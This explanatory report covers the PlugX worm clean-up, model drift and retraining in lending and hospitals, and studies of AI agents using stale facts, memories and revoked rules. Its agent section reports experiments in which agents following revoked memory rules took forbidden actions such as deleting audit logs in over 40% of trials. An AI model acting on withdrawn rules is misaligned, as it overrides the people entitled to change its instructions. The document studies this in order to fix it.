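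The most thorough option, which takes six replies, was to send a small cleaning program. The program removes PlugX from the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time. It also deletes the documents PlugX had copied to the drive and moves the user's files back to where they were.

Aimé and Meslay called this method "very intrusive" because it deletes data and rearranges folders on someone else's drive. It also misses any drive that isn't plugged in when the cleaning program runs, because the program doesn't stay on the computer. A version that stayed would catch more drives, but Sekoia would then be installing permanent software on strangers' computers, which is uncomfortably close to what Mustang Panda did.

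Neither form of removal reaches offline computers or unplugged drives. The researchers concluded that the way the worm spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

Sekoia also had legal reasons to hesitate. The US law that the FBI cited against the hackers makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it a command. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. That wording is broad enough to worry a company deleting malware on its own, although a prosecutor might not want to apply it to such a case. Sekoia left the decision to national authorities.

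### The clean-up in 2024

Sekoia offered governments what it called "sovereign disinfection". A country's authorities would list the networks where they approved removal, and for three months the sinkhole would answer any PlugX request from those networks with a removal command or the cleaning program. The authorities had to choose networks because a computer in one country may connect to the internet through another, for example by satellite.

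French authorities cleaned several thousand computers in the summer of 2024, according to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French Gendarmerie supervised the wider campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infected networks and 22 expressed interest in removal, but only ten carried it out, mainly with the self-delete command.

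In the United States, the FBI got its first warrant on 28 August 2024. Working with the French, it requested each infected computer's internet address and sent the self-delete command only to those in the United States. Each of the nine warrants lasted 14 days, and the FBI had to return to a judge for each new one. The last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced later that month that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

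The table brings together the counts from Aimé and Meslay, Infosecurity Magazine and the Justice Department.

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses contacting the sinkhole on a typical day, up to early 2024 | 90,000–100,000 |
| Addresses contacting it over six months | More than 2.5 million |
| US addresses contacting it, September 2023 to December 2024 | At least 45,000 |
| Addresses that received removal commands in the Sekoia campaign | 5,539 |
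| US computers and networks cleaned | About 4,258 |

The campaign reached a number of IP addresses equal to about 6% of those seen on a typical day. Most countries never authorised removal, so this figure isn't a success rate. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 removal messages, or almost 11 per address. Some of the repeats may have gone to reinfected computers, and others to different computers sharing an address or to computers where an earlier command had failed.

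In the United States, the number of cleaned computers and networks was less than a tenth of the number of addresses. Changing addresses could account for much of that gap, and some owners had probably replaced or cleaned their computers before the first warrant. But in mid-December 2024, after almost four months, the FBI reported a "consistent rate of disinfection" and said that infected US computers were "still numerous". If the command had been close to eliminating the worm, the daily number of disinfections should have been falling.

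Public measurements appear to end around then. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described the number of people affected there as "very low" but gave no figure, and Germany had not been among the most infected countries.

### A worm that came back

The security company Avast found that another USB worm, Retadup, had a design flaw that allowed whoever controlled its server to remove it from infected computers. SecurityWeek reported that French prosecutors approved an operation in July 2019, and police replaced the server with one that made the worm delete itself. Antipov (2026), in *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили*, reports that this removed more than 850,000 infections.

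In 2024 someone began re-registering Retadup's old domain names and using them to install other malware. Nobody has established whether this was the original author. The worm needed little modification. A copy from 2017 could still exchange commands with the revived server in August 2026, according to Antipov's account of Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026).

Kaspersky's software blocked the worm on about 15,000 computers in the first nine months of 2026. This number isn't directly comparable to the 2019 figure of 850,000 infections removed worldwide, because it covers only attempts on computers running Kaspersky's software. The revived worm may well have infected computers without that software.

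The 2019 operation still did a lot of good, because without it many more infected computers would have connected to a revived server. Its weakness was that the old domain names became available again while some infections remained. Keeping a domain name or server address is usually cheap, so whoever runs a clean-up should plan to keep them for many years afterwards.

Taking over an address doesn't work for every network of infected computers. In the 23-year-old Sality network, infected machines pass commands directly to each other. Ahmed (2026), in *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years*, reports that US and European authorities used sinkholes within the network to cut the machines off from the operator. Cutting off an operator is less intrusive than deleting a program, but doesn't by itself remove the program from the machines.

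### Who may shut down the worm

Mustang Panda developed this version of PlugX but had no right to run it on other people's computers, so nobody needed the group's permission to remove it. The owners of the infected computers could have removed it, but most didn't know it was there. Sekoia could shut down almost every connected copy, but it had no legal authority over the computers.

In the US operation, a judge's approval replaced the owners' consent. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the federal criminal procedure rules lets one judge authorise a remote search of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI had already used this rule in 2021, when it sought to uninstall *web shells*, which give hackers remote access, from Microsoft Exchange email servers, according to a Justice Department (2021) affidavit. It also used the rule that year against the Emotet malware. Another Justice Department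 (2021) affidavit reports that a clean-up file reached about 2,000 US computers in under four weeks, but that thousands of others known to have been infected had not received it.

Most owners would presumably agree to have spyware removed, but some would not, such as a company that wants to preserve an infected computer to find out what the hackers stole. The FBI did not ask owners in advance, and it got permission to delay telling them until 11 January 2025, on the grounds that publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware. This reason seems weaker than usual, because the hackers had lost the server they could have used to update these copies, although they may have had other ways in.

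The notices eventually went out through internet providers. The BSI also warns people of infections this way, and heise online reports that this leads to very low clean-up rates. Some American owners may therefore still not know that PlugX was on their computers.

Germany had the same data and command but did not use the command. The Federal Criminal Police Office said it lacked emergency powers over cybercrime at the federal level. Heise online found this hard to reconcile with the office's earlier operation against Emotet, in which it put its own clean-up software on infected computers. The BSI can order internet providers to send clean-up commands, but only under strict conditions, such as a threat to critical infrastructure, and it did not consider such an order appropriate for PlugX.

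Governments thus treated removal as optional, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty obliges its members to clear mined land under their control, whoever laid the mines. Caution is reasonable because a faulty command could damage thousands of computers before anyone noticed, and a government that gets used to deleting programs remotely might start deleting ones that people want. But these risks are better arguments for testing, court approval and short warrants than for leaving a hijackable worm in place. The case for the self-delete command is strong because it removes only PlugX. Cleaning drives without asking is harder to justify because it alters people's own files and still misses most of the drives.

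## Prediction models that lose accuracy after training

A prediction model estimates something unknown, such as whether a borrower will default on a loan, from patterns in past cases. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit those cases, and the numbers usually stay fixed after that. If borrowers later behave differently, the model still scores them by the old pattern.

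The lender still wants to know who will default, so the objective still applies, unlike that of the mine in Hama. But new borrowers no longer behave like past ones. The hospital robot with an outdated map had a similar problem, but it could check a corridor by driving there, while a lender may wait months to find out that a prediction was wrong.

### Input change and concept change

Let *x* stand for the facts a model receives about a case, and *y* for the right answer. The probability of meeting a particular combination of the two is:

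**P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x)**

For a lender, *P(x)* is how common each kind of applicant is, and *P(y | x)* is how often applicants of that kind default. *Temporal drift* is a change in either one over time. It is called an *input change* if *P(x)* changes and a *concept change* if *P(y | x)* changes, so that the correct prediction for the same facts is now different.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a year, 8,000 to people with low debt and 2,000 to people with high debt. In the training data, 5% of the first group and 20% of the second defaulted within a year, so the model predicts 800 defaults. If a recession then doubles both rates but the applications look the same as before, the model still predicts 800 defaults, and the lender gets 1,600.

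A monitor that compares new applications with old ones would find nothing unusual, because 80% of borrowers still have low debt. The model's scores would look normal too, since they depend only on the applications. The lender has to count defaults to see the error, and the count for January's loans won't be complete until the following January. An increase in early defaults might raise suspicion sooner. But if nobody acts until the count is complete, the lender will have made about 10,000 loans priced for half the real risk.

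Even then, the *AUROC*, a common measure of accuracy, would not show the problem. It is the chance that a model ranks a random case that had the outcome above a random case that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In this example the AUROC would rise slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, because people with high debt are still the riskier group. The model has lost its *calibration*, which is the match between predicted and actual rates.

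An input change can also set off an alarm when the model is still accurate. If half the borrowers had high debt but the original default rates still applied, the model would correctly predict 1,250 defaults. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found something similar in a set of 590,000 transactions used to study fraud detection. Of the 428 inputs, 190 differed clearly between the earlier and later halves of the data, but the model did not consistently lose accuracy.

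### Where the 91% figure comes from

A widely repeated figure is that 91% of machine-learning models get worse with time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), an early attempt to measure how models age across several industries.

The researchers used 32 datasets. Fifteen covered flight delays at US airports, eleven covered share prices, four covered waiting times at outpatient clinics, and two covered temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they tried four standard types of model: a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model (the last two combine many decision trees) and a neural network. They simulated ageing as follows:

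1. They picked a random deployment date and trained the model on the year of data before it.
2. They measured the model's mean squared error on test data from that time.
3. They picked a random age for the model and measured its error on data from that many days later. The maximum age was half the time span of the dataset.
4. They divided the later error by the original one. A ratio of 1 meant no change, and 2 meant that the squared error had doubled.

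They ran 20,000 of these simulated deployments with different dates and ages. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes and required each model to start with an R² of 0.7 to 0.9, meaning it accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

Some models stayed accurate for years, and others declined gradually. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model given the same data remained accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed, but the gap between good and bad results widened. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

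The 91% figure means that the researchers saw some decline in about 116 of 128 combinations of a model type and a dataset (4 model types × 32 datasets). They don't state how large a decline had to be to count. The combinations also aren't a representative sample of models in use, since 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or stocks. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, warns against treating the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

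A decline doesn't necessarily make a model useless either. If a model starts with an R² of 0.9 and its squared error doubles, its R² falls to 0.8, as long as the outcome varies as much as before. An R² of 0.8 would still have met the study's entry requirement. The study didn't measure harm, such as patients missing treatment because of a bad forecast. It also simulated models without the updates that many real ones get.

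Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from drift, because one model can fail on data that another handles well. Their results do show that the amount of drift is a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular model will lose. But a fixed model's average error depends only on *P(x, y)*, so it can't rise unless the data changes, even if the change is too subtle to see on a chart.

### Evidence from hospitals

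More recent studies follow individual models for longer. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examined four AI systems that one large healthcare organisation used with real patients for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds throughout.

The table compares tests before deployment with results from the seventh month onwards. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks estimated too high and low risks too low.

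| System | AUROC before | AUROC after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from medical images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. In the first six months, the AUROC of the deterioration and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had already dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. Staff respond when a predicted risk passes a threshold, so a miscalibrated model can produce too many or too few alerts even if it still ranks patients well.

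The loss of calibration had little connection with changes in patients' age, sex and similar characteristics, but a much stronger one with missing and late data. For example, laboratory results were more often still pending when a model ran. These associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline. The study covered a single organisation and did not examine whether any patients were harmed.

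Two studies from Perth, Australia, simulated deployment by running models through past records in date order. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 visits to a children's hospital. Soon after each child arrived, the model estimated their chance of being admitted. Adding up the day's estimates gave a forecast of how many beds the hospital would need.

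Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The average error in its daily forecast rose much more, from 2.7 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from its emergency department. Most of the drift came after January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19.

The other study found no overall loss of ranking ability. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) covers a general hospital that treats adults and children. A model trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUROC of 0.875 from 2018 to 2023, slightly higher than its 0.860 on data from the training years. But its bed forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, or about 12% of daily admissions, an error that a hospital monitoring only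 the AUROC would have missed.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* reports that a surgical mortality model's AUROC also fell only modestly on new patients. These patients differed from the training group, so the fall may not be due to the passage of time.

These results suggest that models' calibration usually deteriorates more easily than their ranking of patients, and that years of good performance can end quickly when hospital practice or the mix of illnesses changes. They don't support a general rate at which models decay.

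### Retraining on a schedule

The children's hospital study offers the clearest comparison of retraining schedules. The table gives averages over the five simulated years.

| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

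Monthly retraining cut the average error by almost two thirds compared with never retraining, and the error did not differ significantly from that with weekly retraining. At the general hospital, retraining reduced the error from 7.4 beds to 4.0 when done every six months and 4.5 when done every three months, which was not a significant difference. The errors still grew over the six years. One likely reason is that each retraining used all the earlier data, so the most recent changes had little weight.

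Using only recent data also has a drawback, because a model can learn patterns that don't last. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a clinical model trained on just the latest year of data lost 11.5% of its performance within two years at a second hospital system, while a method designed to pick out patterns that persist across years lost 2.64%.

Credit models also benefit from regular retraining. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used a dataset of 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Its AUROC averaged 0.608 without updates and 0.661 with yearly retraining. Some of the gain may come from training on more loans, not just newer ones. The simulation also assumes that a lender knows in January which of the previous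 year's loans will default, which no real lender knows.

The same study tested *recalibration*, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing how borrowers are ranked. In the invented credit example, recalibration would double every predicted risk. Recalibrating yearly on the real loans reduced the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026, almost as much as retraining did. The AUROC stayed at 0.608 because recalibration can't correct a model that ranks borrowers in the wrong order.

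Retraining doesn't always restore a model's performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracks a fraud detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 without retraining, and the best retrained version reached only 0.22 in the final period. Fraud had also become rarer, which tends to lower the F1 score even if a detector distinguishes fraud from legitimate payments equally well.

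### Retraining when an alarm goes off

Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only when something has changed, in 3,933 simulated runs using artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan data. Each policy could retrain a model 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy retrained at regular intervals, another when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third when a statistical test detected a change in the error rate.

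Retraining on a fixed schedule usually gave the highest accuracy. On the loan data, models that were never retrained were right 49% of the time after the change, compared with 70% for the schedule, 67% for the error threshold and 69% for the statistical test. The schedule's lead was larger for gradual changes in the artificial data, where it reached 71%, the threshold 61% and the test 55%.

The threshold alarm often reacted to random variation and used up 66% to 77% of its retraining budget before the real change came. The statistical test needed such strong evidence to raise an alarm that it often missed gradual changes.

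A retraining schedule can also fail if each retraining takes longer than the scheduled interval. In one setting, a new model took 520 time steps to train and install, but the schedule called for one every 500, so the system skipped every other retraining.

These results depend on the limited budget. A false alarm wastes much less when retraining takes little computing, and the children's hospital model took about five minutes to retrain on four high-end processors. But checking and approving the new version may well cost more than the computing. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the full cost of retraining against the cost of the mistakes an older model would make.

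Dasari also found that none of these policies mattered much if the model adjusted itself slightly after every case. But the simulation revealed the right answer immediately after each prediction. A lender that waits a year to learn each outcome can't update this way, and an alarm based on prediction errors would be a year late too.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, got better results with a detector that doesn't need outcome data. Their model used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict deaths within two weeks, and the detector looked for changes in the pattern of the model's predictions. Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it alone during the COVID-19 pandemic.

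The Toronto team tuned the detector's sensitivity and the amount of data in each update, and they caution that other hospitals would need to retune both. The detector also can't pick up a pure concept change. In the credit example, the model's scores stayed the same while defaults doubled, so the detector would have found no shift.

Updating a model only when an alarm goes off can save money, even if it doesn't give the best predictions. In Rahman and Tabassum's study, an alarm-based policy led to one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years, and still achieved about 60% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining. However, the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using data from all nine years, which a lender in 2010 could not have done.

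An alarm also doesn't indicate whether a new model will be better than the old one. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) reports on eight ways of forecasting heat demand from 2021 to 2024. Retraining after an alarm improved the average forecast every year and cut one model's error from 30% to 19%. But it made two of the eight worse, and the years with more alarms did not consistently benefit more. It therefore makes sense to compare a retrained model with the old one on recent cases before switching, and to keep the old version in case the new one fails.

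The comparison should cover groups of people as well as averages. In one experiment in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), researchers added laboratory results to a model that flagged the 20% of hospital visits with the highest risk. Patients without laboratory results then ranked lower. Among patients without results who needed admission and were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, the model flagged 6.3% after ordinary retraining but 0.7% after the update. The researchers closed the gap by changing how the alert list worked, after changes to the model had failed to do so.

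### When a model's own use changes the data

Counting outcomes is the only direct way to detect a concept change, but it is often slow. In the four systems Kopanitsa studied, outcomes were available after one to three days for patient deterioration and after two to eight weeks for diagnoses. Staff could see missing inputs immediately, so missing inputs are a useful early warning, even though they don't prove that predictions are wrong.

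A harder problem arises when people act on the predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat all of them, and the treatment reduces the number of cases from the expected 40 to 10. The model then appears to have greatly overestimated the risk. If engineers retrain it on these results without accounting for treatment, it will predict a 10% risk for similar patients. Doctors may then stop treating them, and the number of cases could go back up to 40.

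Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect outcomes, warns that retraining can make a model underestimate the risk for future patients who don't get the treatment. Repeated retraining can also make predictions swing back and forth.

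Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated the effect on monitoring in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). Their model's real accuracy never changed, but when its alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts followed by the predicted outcome appeared about 65% lower than it really was. A hospital could easily abandon a useful model on this evidence. The same effect might explain part of the decline that Kopanitsa measured, since staff saw the predictions and could act on them.

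The proposed correction is to estimate how many outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. This worked well in the simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients could distort that estimate in ways nobody can fully test. Hiding the predictions for a random group of patients would give a more reliable answer, but could deny those patients a useful warning.

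A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves a machine that oxygenates the blood for patients whose predicted chance is above 10%, so these patients don't get it and die. After retraining on their deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. Outcome monitoring would show excellent accuracy, and more frequent retraining would only reinforce the error.

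Theorists disagree about how serious this is in general. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that the more a model changes the data it learns from, the harder it is to generalise from those data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves a more optimistic result, that under certain conditions repeated retraining still settles on consistent predictions if outcomes contain even a small signal that doesn't depend on the model. But consistent predictions can still be harmful. The transplant model settles at 0%, which is accurate only because the hospital withholds the treatment.

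### Withdrawing a model

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will have a limited life because their decline can't be fixed, a better model appears, or changes in medical practice make them obsolete. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting stop thresholds in advance and suspending a tool when safety is at risk. It presents retraining as an option once staff have found the cause of a problem, not an automatic response to every shift.

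None of the studies above measured what happened after a hospital withdrew a model, but the children's hospital figures allow a rough comparison with simply forecasting the previous year's average every day. Average daily admissions in the first two quarters of 2024 were within about one bed of those in the same quarters of 2023. Judging by how much admissions varied, this simple forecast would have been wrong by about 5 beds on a typical day, while the model that nobody had retrained was wrong by 10.6. By then the hospital would have been better off using the previous year's average, though a model retrained weekly would have done better still, with an error of 1.8.

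An expiry date could have forced this decision earlier. If the model had needed renewal after two years, it would have stopped in mid-2021 unless someone had checked it against recent admissions. Most of its decline in accuracy came after that. An automatic stop is riskier for a sepsis alert, because staff may have come to rely on it. The hospital would need to schedule the check well before the expiry date and have another way of spotting sepsis ready in case the model fails.

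## Experiments on AI agents when facts or instructions change

AI agents often keep using what they looked up earlier, and some carry on with an old instruction after receiving a new one. This reduces their expected advantage over a lender's risk model, which can't look things up while it works and keeps the numbers it had when training ended. An agent can correct an outdated fact by reading the source again, but to correct an outdated instruction, it needs a message from someone entitled to change the task and must then act on it.

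### Observations as snapshots

When an agent reads from a file or database, its software copies the text into the *context*, the running record of instructions, actions and results that the language model receives each time it chooses a step. If someone later edits the original, the copy in the context stays the same, so the model does not automatically see the change.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, compare these copies to the caches in a computer, which hold local copies of data that may change elsewhere. They give an exact definition of a *stale observation*. If *o* is what the agent read from a source *R* at an earlier step, then:

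***o* is stale at step *j* if *o* is still in the context and *o* ≠ what reading *R* at step *j* would return**

An agent's observation of a file becomes stale when anything in the file changes, even if the change only corrects a typo, so a stale observation can be harmless. The agent fails when it treats its old copy as current and gives an answer that conflicts with the file.

In one example, an agent maintaining an online shop's code reads a settings file that gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no. Its objective is still valid, and rereading the file would have given it the right answer.

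### Forty questions with a planted error

To measure the problem, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers each depend on facts from several documents. They saved the documents as local files and replaced one or more key sentences with false versions, for example by changing a date or name. As soon as the agent had read a false sentence, the test software restored the true one. An agent that relied on its context instead of rereading the corrected file would probably answer wrongly.

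The researchers compared agents that got no help with agents that got one of three kinds:

- *Alerts* added a line to the agent's next tool result, naming the file that had changed.
- *Forced comparisons* gave the agent a tool that showed the old and new text, and blocked its answer until it had looked at the latest change.
- *Source tracking*, a system called Concord, linked each observation to its source and repaired it when the source changed.

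The table shows correct answers out of 40 for three models. The last column gives the total number of tokens used across all three. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

| Help given | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Alerts | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
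| Forced comparisons | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Source tracking | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| None needed (files never changed) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

All three models answered every question when the files stayed the same, so the questions were not too hard. After a change, the agents without help got about half of the questions wrong, and many of the wrong answers repeated the planted error. Some of the correct answers may have come from the models' training, because HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia.

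The records for GLM 5.2 show why alerts helped only in part. After an alert, the agent answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file, but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't. The agent chose when to reread, so the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Forced comparisons worked better but took many more steps, and in 21 of the 40 tasks the agent used the comparison tool at least twice.

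### Linking each observation to its source

Concord works in three steps:

1. *Registration.* When a tool returns some text, Concord records which source the text came from, which version of the source it was, and which lines the agent saw.
2. *Invalidation.* When a source changes, Concord looks up every observation that came from it, including those held by other agents. It marks an observation as stale only if the edit overlaps with the lines the agent read.
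3. *Repair.* If the change is small, Concord replaces the old text in the context with the new text. If it is large, Concord hides the old text from the model and adds a notice that makes the agent read the source again.

The model therefore doesn't have to detect changes or choose between two versions. Across the three models, source tracking used 46% fewer tokens than forced comparisons and 9% fewer than no help, but 55% more than when the files never changed.

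These results come from a small benchmark built to produce the fault. Every task contained a change that mattered, and the change came right after the agent read the false sentence. The error rate of about one half therefore doesn't indicate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. A perfect score on 40 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

Concord's prototype detects only edits made through one tool, so it would miss a change made by another program. It also doesn't correct conclusions an agent has already drawn from an old observation. If the shop's agent had written a plan based on the threshold of 100, Concord would update the threshold but leave the plan unchanged.

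An agent may also benefit from a refresh for reasons other than the new information. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares recovery methods on 65 tasks in which agents had received stale observations. A full refresh after four actions raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points over no refresh. A refresh with its content removed raised it by about 11. The difference is two tasks, which could easily be chance. Of the ten tasks that failed without a refresh but succeeded with the full one, eight also succeeded with the empty one. The empty refresh may have led agents to look again, which would fit what happened with GLM 5.2 and the alerts.

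### Judging by the clock

Source tracking works only if software can detect that the source has changed. An agent that looked up a share price on someone else's website usually isn't notified when the price changes. The time since the lookup is then a useful clue, because a share price is probably out of date after an hour, while a regulation is probably still correct.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether 18 models use this clue. They wrote conversations for 76 scenarios, each ending in a question that the agent could answer from an earlier lookup or by looking again. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the final question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 of the 5,592 cases in which the judges clearly preferred one response.

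A model's score was the average of how often it looked again when people thought it should and how often it answered directly when people thought that was enough. Choosing at random would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because the models couldn't tell how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

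Timestamps made most models look things up more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. Models also did more lookups in longer conversations, as if they were responding to the number of turns rather than the time elapsed. The Qwen3 models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, quoted a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases and rarely worked out how much time had passed, although the timestamps would have let them do so.

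A short reminder to "be aware of the time elapsed" had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped a few reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, but not most others. Training worked much better. After training on some of the scenarios, small open models improved greatly, even on different ones. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving the model the elapsed time as a hidden number instead of as text in its instructions.

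The test measured agreement with people's preferences, not whether the information had changed. Even an agent with a good sense of time could miss a change. If the shop's threshold had changed a second after the agent read it, no reasonable rule about elapsed time would have caught that.

### Memories that later events undermine

Many agents store notes about their users and reuse them in later conversations. A note can become outdated without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day. Months later, the user mentions a broken leg and asks how to recover. They haven't said anything more about cycling, but an assistant planning their commute should no longer suggest it.

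The researchers built 400 scenarios of this kind and hid the relevant remarks in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked three questions about each one. For the cyclist, these would be:

- whether the user still cycles to work
- a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day", where the assistant should reject the premise
- a request for this week's commute plan, which mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg

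The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Systems often found the newer remark but failed to act on it, and they tended to accept outdated assumptions in the questions. The robot Alice also failed to act on evidence in front of her.

Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that they have moved, though they could be on holiday. Experts checked all the scenarios, but a perfect score may not be the right target. The models tested are from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

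Deleting the old note isn't always the right response either, because it may apply again once the broken leg heals. *PACMI* (2026) adds more generally that an outdated memory may still be accurate as history. It explains that such memories keep coming back because memory systems usually search for notes on a similar topic, and the note about cycling is still highly relevant to a question about commuting. It proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that new evidence about one leads the system to recheck the others.

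*Supersede* (2026) finds that agents with limited memory can read an update but fail to keep it, and that neither a larger model nor a larger memory solves the problem. Training on the task nearly doubled a small model's accuracy on new examples.

### Rules that someone has revoked

The shop's threshold and the cyclist's habits are facts, but an agent's memory can also contain rules for it to follow. A stale rule amounts to an instruction that someone has withdrawn.

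In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five widely used memory systems in nine scenarios. In each scenario, the memory contained an old rule that allowed a harmful action, such as deleting audit logs after 24 hours, and a newer rule that forbade it. The researchers searched the memory with an ordinary question on the subject, passed the results to an agent, and recorded whether it took the harmful action. They used nine models and ran each combination ten times.

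No system enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the old rule had lapsed. One recorded it but did not show this to the software using the memory, while others made the record visible but did not use it in search. Two systems returned both the old and new rules, and ranked the old one first in every scenario. Agents then took the harmful action in more than 40% of trials.

The models had little chance of getting this right from the search results alone. In this common design, the agent receives the text of two conflicting rules without their dates or status, so it has no sign of which is in force. In five of the scenarios, however, the agent's main instructions also forbade the harmful action.

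The settings also matter. The mem0 system withheld expired records by default and returned them only after the researchers overrode that setting. The rules in those records were no longer in use but remained accessible, like Knight Capital's Power Peg.

The researchers' remedy is a filter between the memory and the agent, which removes revoked or conflicting rules before the agent reads them. Organisations can then keep old rules for their records. The filter works only if the memory system shows that a rule has lapsed, or if two rules plainly contradict each other.

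### When the user changes the task

In the experiments above, the agent had to work out that something had changed. Other researchers have tested agents whose users tell them about the change.

Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, simulated 315 customer-service conversations with banks, airlines and shops. Partway through many of them, the customer moves to a new request, for example from unlocking a card to disputing a charge. The benchmark measures three things separately:

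- *Success* is a score that gives partial credit for taking the right actions, following the company's rules and passing on the right information.
- *Delay* is the number of turns before the agent acknowledges the new goal, uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and the agent responds to this at turn 12, starts work at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, the delays are 2, 3 and 5 turns.
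- *Redundant work* is the share of tool calls that repeat very recent ones.

The researchers count a change as *recovered* if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. The table gives their results for newly written tasks.

| Task | Model | Success | Changes recovered | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 60% | 92% | 14% |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 79% | 24% |
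| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 49% | 14% |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 51% | 88% | 89% |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 54% | 66% |

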